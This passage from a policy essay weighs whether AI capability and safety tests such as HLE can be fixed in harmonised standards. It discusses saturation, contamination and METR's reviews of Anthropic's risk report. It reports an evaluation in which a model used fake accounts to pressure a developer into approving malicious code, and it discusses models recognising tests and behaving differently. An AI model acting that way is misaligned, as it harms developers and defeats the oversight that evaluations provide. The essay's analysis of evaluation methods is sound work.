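The table compares how long HLE lasted with how long EN 18286 took.

| Period | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, release to replacement by Artificial Analysis | 23 January 2025 | 27 October 2026 | 21 months |
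| EN 18286, request to citation | 22 May 2023 | 14 October 2026 | Almost 41 months |
| EN 18286, public enquiry to citation | 30 October 2025 | 14 October 2026 | Between 11 and 12 months |

The standard took almost twice as long to produce as HLE took to be replaced. If the Commission had requested a standard containing HLE on the day the exam was released, at the same pace the standard would have been cited in mid-June 2028, almost 20 months after Artificial Analysis dropped the exam.

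HLE was not fully saturated by then, since leading models still differed by many points on it, so a standards committee might have kept it longer than a company that wants a current ranking. But a committee could not solve the problem by choosing the questions at the last moment, because almost a year passed between the public enquiry on EN 18286 and its citation. The HLE score rose by 8.6 points from Claude Fable 5.1 to its successor, 5.2, more than o1's entire score in early 2025.

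Scientific publishing had a similar but smaller problem. *Nature* received the paper on HLE in May 2025 and published it as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) the following January, a year after the exam's release.

Deciding when to change a test is difficult even for an organisation that needs nobody's approval. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that it had held back changes to keep its index stable, but that models were now changing too fast for that. It removed GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning which it considered saturated, and replaced HLE less than two months later.

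An old, easy test of a dangerous ability such as hacking can still support a claim of safety, because a model that fails it is probably not a capable hacker. Once models saturate the test, it can no longer support that claim, and the provider needs a harder test or must rely on safeguards.

### Obstacles to testing dangerous abilities

A standard on dangerous abilities would face other problems even if its questions stayed difficult. One is elicitation, since a model's score can depend on its effort setting. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the firm's index at the lowest effort setting and 58 at the highest, which costs ten times as much per task. The much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 36 at its highest setting. A protocol that let providers choose the setting could therefore make a strong model look weaker than a small one.

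A model's score also depends on the scoring rule. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 simple prompts, in groups of four related prompts. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed on repeated tries and on all the related prompts. A hospital would care about the second figure. For misuse, the relevant figure may be higher than either, because an attacker who can check the answers needs only one success.

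Evaluators must also decide which version of a model to test. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 with safeguards that route many queries about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. Testing the product as sold would partly measure those weaker models. Such a test helps estimate what an ordinary customer can do, but not what someone who stole the model without its safeguards could do.

Leaked test items can instead raise scores. If a model can answer half of 1,000 public questions and saw the answers to 100 of the 1,000 during training, its expected score rises from 50% to 55%. The test's makers could compare this with its score on 500 private questions, but chance alone would produce a gap of at least five points in about one comparison in fifteen. The answers to a tenth of the public questions could therefore leak without leaving clear evidence.

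Testers can take some steps against copied answers. In its HLE runs with tools, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, had a model review the transcripts for copied answers, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on private questions or questions with private answers. Keeping questions or answers private protects the test but makes its results harder to reproduce.

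Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 pressured a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test. The good result is evidence of safety if training caused it, but little evidence of behaviour outside the test if recognition did. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

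HLE could publish most of its questions because they contained nothing about weapons. Tests of dangerous abilities often cannot publish theirs, and companies are hard to compare without shared tasks. In Anthropic's results for CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5.2 scores 76.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber 61%. According to a footnote, the two scores come from different tasks, so the 15-point gap could reflect the models or the tasks.

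The link between a test score and real harm is weak too. Phan and colleagues caution that a high score on HLE would show expert performance on closed questions, but would not by itself show that a model can do independent research. Anthropic's own figures illustrate how poorly exam results can predict practical work:

| Model | HLE with tools | Remote Labor Index, a test of practical work |
|---|---|---|
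| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | 41.3% |

Claude Opus 5.5 scores more than ten points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the exam but almost the same on practical work. Claude Fable 5.2 scores only 6.5 points higher than Opus 5.5 on the exam but nearly twice as high on practical work. Predicting harm from exam scores is even harder than predicting practical performance, because harm also depends on the attacker's skill and equipment and on the victim's defences.

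### What METR concluded about Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 report combines many kinds of evidence into a chain of numbered claims. It concludes, among other things, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this conclusion for the evaluation organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

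Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind the judgement would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

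Nobody knows how often current methods would miss a misaligned model, whereas the rate at which HIV tests miss infections is known. If the case for safety is based mostly on models' limited ability, it also becomes weaker with each more capable model.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after its comments.

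METR has had similar difficulty with another risk, that AI systems will speed up AI research beyond human control. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report's February 2026 edition did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. METR had much more access to non-public data for the August edition. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

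Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might have started a debate without settling the question.

### The case for standardised protocols

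Supporters of standardisation can accept that no list of questions will last. A standard could fix the test procedure and how results are reported, while leaving the questions in a pool that can be renewed. This would avoid the problem with the blood-screening rules, where replacing one reagent requires an amendment.

Artificial Analysis already renews its tests in this way. It removed saturated and public questions from AA-Omniscience, which tests what models know and whether they invent answers, then added new questions and corrected others. Scores fell by an average of two points. For CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics questions, it dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. This made the test harder but left only 40 questions.

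A regulator could keep such versions comparable by running several models on both the old and the new set. If the models averaged two points lower on the new set, a threshold of 60% would become 58%. This works only if the change affects all models roughly equally, and the reversed ranking of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 suggests it may not.

It is also unclear whether the presumption of conformity would cover questions added later, because the Commission assesses and cites a particular text. A standard could require providers to use the AI Office's latest pool of questions, but the AI Office would then control an important part of the test, much as it would with a common specification.

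Another way to standardise without fixing the test questions is to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A standard could list the claims a provider must support, such as that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that safeguards would stop its misuse, and let the provider choose current tests as evidence. Anthropic's numbered claims resemble this approach. METR's criticism shows its weakness, because an argument can be clearly structured and still lack adequate evidence. A presumption of conformity based on the structure would protect a provider even when the evidence was inadequate.

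### The case against standardising now

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the industry will probably need shared, enforced standards to manage the risk of losing control of AI. But she argues that the basis for them is missing, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, and companies' claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. It is also hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on safety benchmarks.

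A standard written under these conditions could lock in poor methods, and the presumption of conformity would protect providers that relied on them. Companies would also have a reason to spend their testing budgets on the required procedure instead of on developing better ones.

According to the forum post *the perilous state of frontier ai*, METR tried and failed in June 2026 to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software tasks without help. If a standard had required this measurement, the provider would have had no valid result.

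Cotra's argument is much less persuasive against reporting rules. She wants independent investigators to publish enough evidence for outside scientists to form their own views and for competitors to copy useful safety methods. Voluntary publication may not be enough, because companies have commercial reasons to withhold such details, as Anthropic's redactions show.

### Frontier tests and the six conditions

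To help decide between these arguments, the table checks HLE and tests of dangerous abilities against the conditions that make a fixed HIV test workable.

| Condition | HLE | Tests of dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Defined quantity | Yes: the share of correct short answers | Clear for hacking puzzles, unclear for loss of control |
| Reference material | An answer key with some errors | Known solutions to some tasks; no collection of models known to be dangerous |
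| Agreed threshold | None | Companies set and revise their own |
| Representative sample | No: the makers selected questions that models failed | Hard to achieve, since real attacks vary and many have never happened |
| Slowly changing target | No: replaced after 21 months | No |
| Test object that does not respond to testing | Partly: a model may have learned leaked answers | No: models may recognise a test |

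Renewable question pools help most with the problem of fast-changing models. They also limit leakage, and a broad pool can be more representative, but they cannot set a threshold or stop a model from recognising a test. Reporting rules clarify what is being measured and let others repeat the work, but they do not make a weak test valid. Safety cases can combine evidence where no single sample is representative, but they rely on a reviewer's judgement.

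The case for standardising tests is therefore much stronger for some risks than for others. Hacking tasks have countable results, and testers can write new tasks, check the solutions in advance and report every setting. A standard procedure for them looks feasible now, provided that it does not treat a model's failure on a fixed set of tasks as proof that the model is safe. A pass mark for loss of control would have no sound basis yet, because testers lack a defined quantity to measure, reference cases and an agreed threshold, and the model might behave differently when tested.
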